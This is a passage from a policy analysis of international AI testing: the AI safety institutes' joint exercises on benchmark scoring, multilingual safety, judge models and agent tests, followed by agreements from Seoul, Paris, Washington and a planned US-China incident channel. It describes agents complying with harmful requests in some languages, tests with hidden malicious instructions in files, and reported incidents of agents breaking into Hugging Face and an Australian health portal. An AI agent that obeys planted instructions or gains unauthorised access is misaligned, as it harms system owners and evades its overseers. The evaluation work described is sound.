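The corrected British and American scores on GSM8K still differ by 1.6 points. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty of the difference is √(0.6² + 0.5²), or about 0.8. The published account doesn't define its ± values and gives none for Singapore's scores, so any interpretation is conditional. If the ± values are standard errors, the gap is about twice its standard error, just enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. If they are 95 per cent intervals, chance is a very unlikely explanation.

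The size of the test supports the first reading. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). GSM8K's public test set has 1,319 problems, so the formula gives 0.6 points for Britain and 0.5 for the United States, the same as the published values.

Even so, the calculation treats the two scores as if each institute had drawn its own problems. Both used the same ones, so an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A better method is to count the problems that one institute's run solved and the other's did not. A gap of 1.6 points is about 21 problems. The usual test divides that difference by the square root of the number of disagreements and treats a result above 2 as unlikely to be chance. If the runs disagreed on 25 problems, 23 in favour of the American run and 2 in favour of the British, the result is 4.2. If they disagreed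 on 81, 51 in favour of the American run and 30 in favour of the British, it is only 2.3. The institutes had exchanged the logs needed for this count but did not publish the count.

A gap of this size would matter only if a rule's threshold fell between the two scores. Publishing the gap with a defined uncertainty would give AI testers something like the degree of equivalence that metrologists use.

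### Errors and choices

The institutes could remove most of the gap on GSM8K because it came from mistakes. If the software fails to recognise a correct answer, or a length limit cuts the model off before it finishes, the score is wrong by the institute's own standards. Once Singapore's staff had seen the transcripts, they had good reason to change the figure, and doing so did not require them to accept anyone else's view of what the test was for.

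The gap on SQuAD2.0 came instead from how the teams prompted the model. The American team asked it to reason step by step, gave it detailed instructions and spent extra time improving them. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions. The American score was 9.4 points above the British one, but their approaches differed in several ways, so the scores don't show how much each difference contributed.

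The scoring rule may have contributed as well. F1 combines precision P, the share of words in the model's answer that also appear in the reference answer, with recall R, the share of the reference answer's words that the model produced:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

If the reference answer is "Paris" and the model replies "It was in Paris", recall is 1, precision is 1/4 and F1 is 0.4. A model that has learned from its instructions to reply only "Paris" gets an F1 of 1, although it has understood the passage no better.

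None of the three teams had made a mistake on SQuAD2.0. The British score estimates how well the model performs with simple instructions, and the American score estimates how well it performs after an expert has worked on the prompt. A consumer regulator might prefer the first, while a government worried about skilled attackers needs the second. The parties to an agreement would have to choose one or ask for both, because debugging can't settle which is right. The three institutes favoured reporting a range of scores across prompting strategies.

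A test setting that looks like an error can be deliberate. For example, a length limit may cut answers off by accident, or an institute may have set it low to learn what a model can do with little compute. Outsiders can tell which only if the institute wrote down its intention beforehand. The teams discussed doing this through preregistration, in which researchers fix their methods before they collect data.

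A government that wants its own developer's model to look harmless can exploit a dispute over prompts more easily than one over parsing errors. It can insist on basic prompts and call this a reasonable choice, but an institute that keeps an obvious parsing error after others have pointed it out looks incompetent or dishonest.

### The second exercise: ten languages and an automated judge

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), the members learned from the pilot and agreed on the prompts for a cybersecurity test before they started, which saved them time afterwards.

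Britain ran all the cybersecurity tests itself, which removed most opportunities for the institutes to disagree. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes reports 800 attempts on one benchmark (40 tasks in two languages, ten times each) and 130,000 on another from France. Other members translated tasks and analysed the logs. This division of work resembles the "one job, one person" rule that the IAEA and Euratom adopted in 1992. It is efficient, but it prevents the kind of comparison that exposed Singapore's error in the pilot.

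The larger part of the exercise tested whether models respond as safely in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules). Members translated them into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore then ran the prompts on two models with public weights, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems.

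The report leaves some doubt about which models these were. It gives the size of both as 20 to 30 billion parameters (weights), but the openly released version of Mistral Large has 123 billion. Anyone repeating the work would first have to find out whether the name or the size was wrong.

Human reviewers judged an average of 85.1 per cent of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The report doesn't specify which model received which score. Results in other languages were usually slightly worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model responded acceptably only about half the time. On privacy, results were worse in English than in several other languages.

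#### When the judge is also a model

People can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so testers increasingly use a second language model as a judge. In this exercise the judge model marked every response, and reviewers from the member institutes then marked them independently. The model and the reviewers disagreed on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese responses, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu, 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin, 8.9 per cent of the Farsi, 8.3 per cent of the French and 6.7 per cent of the Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on no more than 5 per cent.

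The judge's most common mistake was accepting a harmful response because it contained a warning. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model recommended getting legal advice but also explained what condition the hair had to be in. The judge accepted the response because it was factual and contained a warning, but the human reviewer rejected it because the detail about the hair helped the user violate the man's privacy.

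Such mistakes can make two languages look different when the model behaves the same in both. Let d be the share of responses on which judge and human disagree, and s the share of those disagreements in which the judge is more lenient. The judge's acceptance rate is then higher than the human rate by

d(2s − 1)

At the Japanese error rate of 18.9 per cent, the judge overstates the model's safety by 18.9 percentage points if all its errors are too lenient, and by nothing if they are evenly split between too lenient and too strict. The same judge may therefore bias two institutes' results by different amounts if they test in different languages.

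Human reviewers also disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw a prompt again. Most languages had few reviewers. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the differences in marks between English and other languages to real differences in what the model wrote.

One case arose from a difference in copyright law. A prompt about intellectual property concerned a poem by T.S. Eliot, who died in 1965. The Canadian reviewers, who judged the Cantonese responses by Canadian law, pointed out that Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016. In the European Union, another member, it lasts until the end of 2035. Helping someone copy the poem is therefore harmless in Canada but unlawful in the EU. A common test has to specify whose law applies or leave the question out.

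For the next exercise, the members used two judge models instead of one. They also started hiding the judges' marks from the main sheet that reviewers filled in, and asking reviewers to record nonsense, invented facts and contradictions separately from unsafe behaviour.

### The third exercise: agents

An agent is a language model that can use software tools, for instance to read files or send messages. In the third exercise, in July 2025, the nine members from the second exercise tested agents in two strands. The United States, which had led the pilot and helped analyse the second exercise, did not take part.

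*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. Singapore led the first strand, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. This strand tested two agents, Model A (larger, with private weights) and Model B (smaller, with public weights), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. It added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tools were simulated, so an agent that agreed to steal money did not move any real money.

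In 93 of the tasks, the user asked for something harmful, and the agent passed only if it refused. In 38, the user's request was innocent, but a file or web page contained a hidden malicious instruction that the agent had to ignore. In the remaining 25, the request was innocent but ambiguous or easy to carry out unsafely. For example, an agent asked to email someone might find two contacts with the same name and should then ask which one the user meant.

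| Language | Model A (% passed) | Model B (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 57 | 24 |
| Japanese | about 52 | about 25 |
| French | 51 | 35 |
| Kiswahili | 51 | 20 |
| Hindi | 48 | 26 |
| Farsi | 47 | 21 |
| Korean | 40 | 20 |
| Mandarin | about 39 | about 27 |
| Telugu | about 33 | about 14 |

The figures for Japanese and Mandarin are calculated from results by type of task, and those for Telugu are the lowest rates in the main report. The averages across languages were about 46 per cent for Model A and 23 per cent for Model B. Model A did best in English and Model B in French.

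The overall rate is hard to interpret. An agent that refused every request would be useless, but it would pass all 93 harmful tasks, fail the other 63, and score about 60 per cent, which is higher than any result in the table. The French institute recommended separate rates for each type of task, which would avoid the problem.

Poor language skills could also be mistaken for safety. Agents followed hidden instructions less often in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian reviewers suspected that the agents understood the Farsi instructions less well. If so, improving the agents' Farsi could make them more dangerous. In Telugu, the safeguards were clearly weaker. Both agents refused in English to impersonate a phone company and ask a customer for a payment PIN, but complied when the request was in Telugu.

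#### Two wrongs that cancelled out

Judging agents proved harder than judging answers because the judge has to follow a whole series of actions. *International joint testing exercise*, a summary from the UK AI Security Institute, reports average disagreement with human reviewers of about 23 per cent for one judge model and 28 per cent for the other. The judge models sometimes passed an agent that had begun a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, which human reviewers considered partial compliance.

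The Japanese institute's figures for English show that an overall pass rate can hide a judge's errors. For one agent, human reviewers passed 46 of the 93 harmful tasks, while the judge passed 61. Of the 38 tasks with hidden instructions, the reviewers passed 25 and the judge passed 10. Each passed 17 of the 25 ambiguous tasks. The judge was too lenient about harmful requests and too strict about hidden instructions, but both totals were 88 out of 156, so an institute that compared only the totals would have found perfect agreement.

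The institutes also calculated their statistics differently within the same report, even where they shared a definition. Different annexes give Model A's pass rate in English as 57.1, 59.53 and 60 per cent. The main text gives 41 per cent as the highest rate of disagreement for the weaker judge, whereas the Australian annex on Mandarin gives 45 per cent for fraud and 65 per cent for leaks. One probable reason is how they treated tasks that human reviewers had marked as impossible to judge. The main formula leaves these out, but the Australian reviewers say such tasks pushed up their figures.

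#### The cybersecurity strand

Britain led the second strand, working with Australia and the European Union's AI Office to test models E and F, whose weights are public. They used two sets of hacking exercises, Intercode (79 exercises) and the harder Cybench (40). The institutes first ran a common baseline to check that their set-ups matched. Each then varied a setting, such as the agent's instructions, its tools or the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it could use.

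Most of these changes made little difference. In one set of runs, Model E solved about 68 per cent of Intercode tasks and 11 per cent of Cybench tasks with the standard instructions, and 62 and 9 per cent when the testers told it to reason in more detail. Raising the token limit from 2.5 to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. In the pilot, by contrast, scores obtained with different prompts differed by nearly ten points. The effect of a setting depends on the test and the model, so a protocol that works for one test may not work for another.

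Repeating the tests mattered more. On about half of the Intercode tasks (49 per cent for Model E and 57 per cent for Model F), the model succeeded in some of its ten attempts and failed in others. Two testers who each tried every task once could therefore get noticeably different results. After five attempts, further attempts reduced the uncertainty only slightly.

Using the same settings did not always give different models the same test conditions. Temperature controls how often a model chooses less likely words. When the testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that this was because Model F had other settings that excluded very unlikely words at any temperature. However, their list of key findings swaps the two models and says that Model F declined. UK AISI's summary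 repeats the mistake. Because the models are anonymous, readers can't use another test to check which one declined.

Some failures came from faults in the tests rather than from the models. One Intercode task told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the actual file was "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. In another task, the agent couldn't download a file because of a fault in the test environment. A keyword search found signs of similar problems in 13 per cent of Model E's failed attempts and 40 per cent of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks by other means, so the problems don't explain all the failures. But every institute that uses the same faulty task will get the same low score, so agreement between institutes doesn't rule out a shared error, as with the seismologists' Nevada formula.

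### Friendly conditions

All three exercises mostly used public benchmarks and openly available models, which made disagreements unusually easy to resolve. But tests for dangerous abilities often have to stay secret. In the pilot, the members also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to show differences between good models.

Model A and one of the judges in the third exercise had private weights, but the institutes had little need to negotiate with a developer over access to an unreleased model, who could keep the logs, or whether to switch off the model's safeguards. They also wanted to cooperate. China is not a member of the Network, so the exercises can't show how American and Chinese testers would behave after getting different results.

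The experiments show that goodwill is not enough to make the institutes' scores agree. Rival governments would face the same technical problems with fewer ways to solve them.

### What the Network agreed on

Members discussed these lessons in San Diego in late 2025. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* summarized the discussion in February 2026. The members agreed on broad principles, such as stating a test's purpose before running it and describing methods fully enough for others to repeat them.

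*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more detailed advice to outside evaluators who run existing tests with automated scoring. It treats scoring and prompting differently, much like errors and choices. Scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings should be the same only if that suits the purpose of the test, because a prompt that works badly for one model gives little evidence of what that model could do.

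The document also explains how to improve prompts without inflating the score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 equally good prompts, and each score has an independent standard error of 2 points. The best of the 20 will on average look about 3.7 points better than it is, by luck. The evaluator should therefore explore with two to five questions, refine the prompts on another 70 to 80 per cent of the set, and take the final score from the remaining 20 to 30 per cent. This is practical for GSM8K, where at least 260 problems would remain for the final score. For Cybench, at most 12 tasks would remain, and a success rate near one half would have a standard error of about 14 points. The document describes its percentages as only a rule of thumb and says the number of questions matters more.

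Together, the two texts settle some matters and leave others open.

| Matter | Agreed | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Define what the test should measure before running it | Whether a test needs a theory of how the ability could cause harm |
| Scoring | Use the same criteria and graders; check judge models against people | How much disagreement with people is acceptable |
| Prompts and settings | Fit them to the purpose, tune them on separate questions and record every change | Which work to do first when time and money are short |
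| Records | Keep full logs, the model version, its provider, the settings and the code version | What to share when details could help an attacker |
| Reports | State uncertainty, describe each test separately and make the main findings easy to understand | How flexible a report template should be |
| Languages | Consider different languages and cultures | Whose law and customs decide what counts as harmful |
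| Whole systems | Test the finished system as well as the model | Which methods to use |

Some of the open questions in the table come directly from the Network's exercises, including what rate of disagreement is acceptable and which jurisdiction's law applies. Neither text resolves these two questions.

The guidance would probably have prevented Singapore's first error, because it recommends that evaluators begin with small runs, read transcripts and compare their scores with published ones. It would not have removed the gap on SQuAD2.0, because the British and American teams could both have followed it, documented their different purposes and still reported 73.3 and 82.7. The guidance also doesn't specify how close two results must be to count as the same, or require one institute to accept another's results. The OECD's rules for chemical tests went further towards requiring acceptance,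 but they took much longer to write.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes three papers in which individual members begin to answer some of the open questions. The French institute advises evaluators with little money to decide first which results would change a decision, then start with light tests and go deeper only if these find something. Singapore's paper covers testing whole systems under realistic conditions. The Canadian institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test's purpose and method while withholding dangerous datasets and successful jailbreaks. In an agreement, governments would also need to settle who decides which details are dangerous.

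The July 2026 guidance explicitly excludes agents, safeguard testing and the interpretation of results. The Network plans to address agents next, a year after its members tested them together.

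## The record so far: agreements on testing AI models

Government institutes mostly used models whose weights anyone could download in their joint exercises, so they seldom needed a developer's permission. But testing a model before its release requires the developer's cooperation, which developers have so far mostly given voluntarily, under promises that differ in who made them and to whom.

### The first promises and the first joint test

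At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and China's Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each company promised to assess its most advanced models for severe risks, to define thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

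Nobody administers the Seoul commitments or officially decides whether a company's framework fulfils them. Each company sets its own thresholds, which can differ from other companies'. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025. Outsiders can read a framework but can't check whether the company followed it when releasing a particular model, because the company keeps its test results and the arguments about them private.

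In April 2024 the United States and Britain signed a memorandum in which their institutes planned at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model. The institutes soon went further and tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that October. They tested its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards, which known jailbreaks usually got past. In December they published a similar test of OpenAI's o1.

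The American institute had negotiated access with Anthropic and OpenAI in August. Each institute ran its own tests and reported its results alongside the other's, so neither had to accept the other's method. They presented the findings on Claude as preliminary and did not judge whether Anthropic should release it. They published the results about a month after the release, and the public could not tell from them whether Anthropic had changed anything in response.

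### The Network as an institution

The Network first met in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It isn't based on a treaty, and its members publish practices on which they have reached consensus. In December 2025 they renamed it and made Britain the coordinator. The coordinator can arrange meetings and propose work but can't order a member to run a test or accept a result. The United States, for instance, did not take part in the third joint exercise.

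The new name replaces "safety" with "measurement", which is a narrower task. Ten governments with different laws can agree on measurement more easily because each still decides how to respond to a bad result, as in the OECD's system for chemicals.

The American member is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), CAISI founded the Network, takes part to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for American interests. Other members pursue their own interests too, and the same statement calls for measurement science of the highest standard. But the statement gives China little reason to accept the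 Network's methods as neutral if governments ever want to extend them to Chinese models.

NIST and China's national metrology institute both belong to the 1999 arrangement on calibration certificates, despite the rivalry between their countries. They can accept each other's certificates for masses and voltages because either institute can repeat the measurement, and the objects measured reveal no secrets. With an unreleased AI model, the other institute can't repeat the test, and sharing the model would reveal secrets.

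### What the Paris signatories promised

The Paris declaration of November 2026 goes beyond the Network because companies signed it alongside governments. In the text on Government.nl, developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, without specifying to whom or by when. They also commit to support testing by "qualified independent evaluators", but only where this is appropriate, proportionate to the risk, and in line with existing practices and arrangements. Downs and colleagues would call the testing commitment shallow, because a developer that already lets an outside evaluator test some of its models could reasonably conclude that it need not change anything.

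The developers were firmer about shutdown mechanisms. They agreed to have a way of stopping any model within their control, including during training and internal use. An outside evaluator could in principle ask to see such a mechanism work. But a company that has published a model's weights doesn't control the copies other people have downloaded, so it can't switch them off. The developers only acknowledge the risk that people will remove safeguards from those copies.

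The wording on warnings weakens as it becomes more specific. The signatories commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but they only "recognize the value" of classifying incidents the same way and of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, failures to control an AI system, and earlier signs of serious harm. They leave for later whether this needs a new mechanism for cooperation and what it would cover. Policy makers do commit to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels. This may be the easiest clause to check, since each government can open a channel by itself and an employee can find out whether it exists.

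The official versions of the declaration differ. Both Government.nl and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that need urgent results, but Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) omits the word from the same sentence. The Canadian page went online earlier on the day of the signing, so it may reproduce a draft. It lists six governments and ten companies. The Dutch page, dated the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese developer, possibly by mistake. These discrepancies are small, but anyone who wanted to hold the signatories to the declaration would first have to establish who signed it and which text they signed.

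The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless took part in the discussion, and that the signatories set no shared limits on risk. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked enforcement power. The presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, which the declaration allows.

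Only Britain, Canada, France and Japan appear on both the Dutch list of signatories and the Network's list of members. If the signatories want the Network to make their results comparable, they will need help from governments that have not endorsed the declaration, including the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

### Promises made in Washington

On 29 September 2026, Google, Meta, Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Under the voluntary accord, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, September 2026).

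Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that under the accord the companies are to identify and fix safety problems, but have no deadlines for this and need not tell a regulator about the problems. They read the accord as leaving most safety testing to the companies. It is unclear how far the government would check those tests, or whether any agency would have enough computing power to run its own. An external auditor could provide some of the missing oversight, but outsiders would need to know what the auditor may examine and whether it can publish criticism without the company's consent.

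The same questions arise for embedded evaluators, outside testers who would work inside a company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to them in an essay on 12 September, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Embedded evaluators could see models during training and internal use, which an institute that tests only before release would miss. But they might also come to depend on the company for access and information, and perhaps for pay. The IAEA's inspectors were dependent in a milder way when they relied on Euratom's measurements, and they kept the right to make some of their own.

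### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The US and China, whose companies build the most powerful AI models, have agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. They discussed an official dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. On 20 September, Bessent proposed a notification system to Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the next day that the US had kept chip export controls out of the discussion and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal.

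Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington later that week. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) describes an agreement, but Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, write that the summit ended without a formal one. Both accounts can be right, because the leaders could have agreed to set up a channel without signing a text on how it would work. The White House said the two leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but in November Chinese state media were still using "artificial intelligence" when reporting Xi's remarks.

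The missing details would determine which incidents the channel covers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

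These thresholds would produce very different numbers of alerts. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese platform, Triolo's threshold would clearly have required a warning, but Chan's might not have if the damage was modest. Agents may try to enter other people's systems fairly often, so Triolo's lower threshold could produce so many alerts that officials stop treating them as urgent. Under Chan's, a warning might come only after the harm. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, separates accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and a government would probably be much slower to report an attack of its own.

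A two-country channel also leaves out every other country. Australia said that an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government's health data portals, but it would have received nothing through a channel between Washington and Beijing.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish the channel and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is easier than exchanging results, because neither side has to open a model or reveal a weakness. But if Chinese and American testers described their prompts, tools and scoring rules, each could better judge the other's claims, and they might find differences like those that separated the American and British scores in the Network's pilot.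 A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

#### The Shenzhen meeting

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The two positions are compatible because the two governments can maintain a channel with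 each other without adopting global rules.

The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This agreement concerns how armed forces use AI and does not cover who tests it. The presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

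Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that September's limited results may already be close to the most that relations between the United States and China allow. The United States leads in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which gives both a reason to disclose little. He still thought that talking could build confidence. A channel for warnings requires each side to admit that something has gone wrong, but not to give up its advantage.

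### Agreed and operating

| Arrangement | What the parties agreed | What they had done by 21 November 2026 | What outsiders can't check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Companies set risk thresholds and publish frameworks | Twelve companies had published frameworks by 2025 | Whether a company followed its framework |
| The Network | Members cooperate on measuring AI models | Three joint exercises and published guidance | The identity of some models and the full logs |
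| Paris declaration | A common evaluation framework and a shared repository | Signed the text and invited others to join | Which models developers will open to evaluators |
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Signed the text; officials were designing incident reports | What an auditor may see and publish |
| US-China channel | Alerts about serious incidents | Held talks and announced the plan | The threshold for an alert and who would answer it |

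Most of the practical experience in the table comes from the Network, whose members promised each other the least. Its work didn't require companies to reveal incidents or governments to admit them. The other arrangements are also newer, with three of the five dating from September 2026 or later, so their limited record is only weak evidence that they will fail.

### What a government can pass on

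A government can use an incident channel to report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo told VOA that each country would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, then an agreed threshold for telling the other country, and probably some technical staff to run it.

Neither country has a complete system. Lee and Hedlin write that no federal law or regulation specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. The administration's Super Intelligence Force is developing ways to report breaches and hacks, but it is not a regulator, so a body with legal authority would have to enforce its recommendations. Some states have passed their own reporting laws. In California, companies report critical safety incidents to the state's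 Office of Emergency Services, which can forward the reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

China's government has more authority over its companies but divides it among many bodies, including the Cyberspace Administration, the industry and science ministries, and the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main planning agency. The Cyberspace Administration has recently called for safety testing, traceable models and protection against loss of control. Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, the Slovene version of Lee and Hedlin's article, adds that some of the agencies lack technical capacity. Many of the best experts work at private research institutes, which can't require companies to open their most advanced models or internal logs. An American warning could therefore reach an official who doesn't know which agency should act on it,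 and a Chinese company might not disclose an incident because its regulator didn't know what to ask.

A rough calculation with illustrative figures shows how much information could be lost through the domestic gap. Suppose companies notice 80 per cent of the serious incidents their models cause and report half of those to their government, which passes on 80 per cent of those reports. The other government then learns of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, of all serious incidents. If a law raises the companies' reporting rate from 50 to 90 per cent, that share rises to about 58 per cent.

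The gap also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose the receiving government starts a month believing there is a 20 per cent chance of a serious incident on the other side. If it hears nothing, it should lower that estimate to about 15 per cent under voluntary reporting and to about 10 per cent with the law. Silence is only mildly reassuring in either case, and it could mislead officials who took it as proof that nothing had happened.

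### What the testing bodies can demand

The institutes that would carry out a testing agreement have unequal powers and budgets.

| Testing or supervising body | Can it require access to a model? | Annual budget |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, United States | No; developers agree to tests | About $15 million |
| AI Security Institute, Britain | No; developers agree to tests | Nearly $90 million |
| AI Office, European Union | Yes, through the European Commission's powers under the AI Act | No comparable figure for testing alone |
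| Cyberspace Administration and other agencies, China | Broad authority over companies, but no specialised central testing body | No single figure |

The American and British budgets come from an opinion article by Lee and Hedlin and may cover different activities. Lee and Hedlin compare the budgets with the number of notable models each country produced in 2025, 59 for the United States and one for Britain. That gives CAISI about $250,000 for each American model. The comparison overstates Britain's advantage, because its institute also tests American models. But it also shows that Britain is in an unusual position, because its institute is the best funded of the four yet depends largely on the goodwill of foreign companies.

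Staff numbers are harder to compare. The AI Security Institute says it employs more than 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office reported more than 125 people in 2025, but its staff also write guidance and support European industry, so the number who can evaluate a frontier model is smaller. China's research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association in early 2025 to deal with foreign institutes. Foreign testers can talk to the association, but it can't order a Chinese developer to give them access to a model.

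A mutual recognition agreement among these bodies would therefore include some that can require access to a model and others that have to request it. The EU's office would probably face restrictions on sharing the details of a result it obtained by legal order, and the British institute would need the developer's permission to share those of a result it obtained under a confidentiality agreement. The parties would have to write rules for both situations before they could rely on each other's tests.

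### Calls for an international agency

Some governments want a body above the national institutes. The idea predates the current agreements. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and a dialogue among governments, but neither tests models.

The leaders who signed September's call for control of frontier models proposed something stronger, a UN institution that would work on standards and verification and bring governments together when an AI system crosses a defined capability threshold. Hindustan Times reported that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, supported the idea and said members should build on existing mechanisms. The signatories include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore and the president of the European Commission,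 so the proposal also has support inside the Network.

If a meeting is to be called when a model crosses a threshold, someone has to detect the crossing. Testers who use different prompts may disagree about whether the same model has crossed it. The institution would need either its own testers or a rule for choosing between national results, and either way a developer would have to provide access. An agency without American participation could still set standards and train testers from countries that have no institute, but it would have great difficulty inspecting the models that prompted the proposal.

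Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 may offer another route. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, has said he will put AI at the forefront of the presidency and has offered the expertise of Britain's institute. The G20 includes both the United States and China. It has no permanent staff, so its members could agree on a standard there but would have to find someone else to run the tests.

### Voluntary and binding arrangements

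Voluntary arrangements are quick because they don't have to wait for a legislature. The American and British institutes published their first joint test of an unreleased model less than eight months after signing the memorandum. Voluntary arrangements are also easier to revise, which matters while testing methods are immature. If governments had written the pilot's prompts and length limits into law in 2024, officials might have had to repeat Singapore's parsing error until legislators amended the law. Companies may speak more openly to testers who can't fine them, and the United States can take part in a voluntary network while its president rejects global rules.

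Supporters of binding rules can accept the point about methods, because a law can require a developer to give a qualified institute access before release and leave the test itself to technical staff, who can revise it as often as they like. The point about openness is harder to judge, because confidential exchanges between companies and institutes leave little public evidence. The choice between voluntary and binding rules need not be permanent. ICAO's safety audits, for example, were voluntary at first and became compulsory within a few years.

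The gaps in the present arrangements are the strongest evidence for binding rules. Developers choose which promises to make and to whom. Google and Meta signed in Washington but did not sign the Paris declaration, while Microsoft and Mistral did the reverse. Companies can also withdraw access, and they have most reason to do so when a test might delay an expensive launch. BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, noted that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the Paris commitments.

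A binding rule needs someone with authority over the developer. The EU can impose conditions on a foreign company that wants to sell in its market, but it can do little about a model that the company uses only internally in another country. A duty in the developer's home country would cover those models and close the gap in incident reporting. The government could then use a voluntary channel to share what it learned. This combination requires less diplomacy than a treaty, but it depends on legislation in the countries with the most developers, and in the United States the federal bills have stalled.

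How much the legal form matters depends on how often developers would refuse voluntary tests, which nobody outside the institutes and the companies knows. Institutes announce the tests they have run, so the public usually doesn't learn when a developer refuses one, or when an institute doesn't ask because it expects a refusal. The British and American institutes could help settle the argument by publishing how often they ask for access before release, how often they get it and how much time they have for testing.

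## The record so far: rules on reporting training compute

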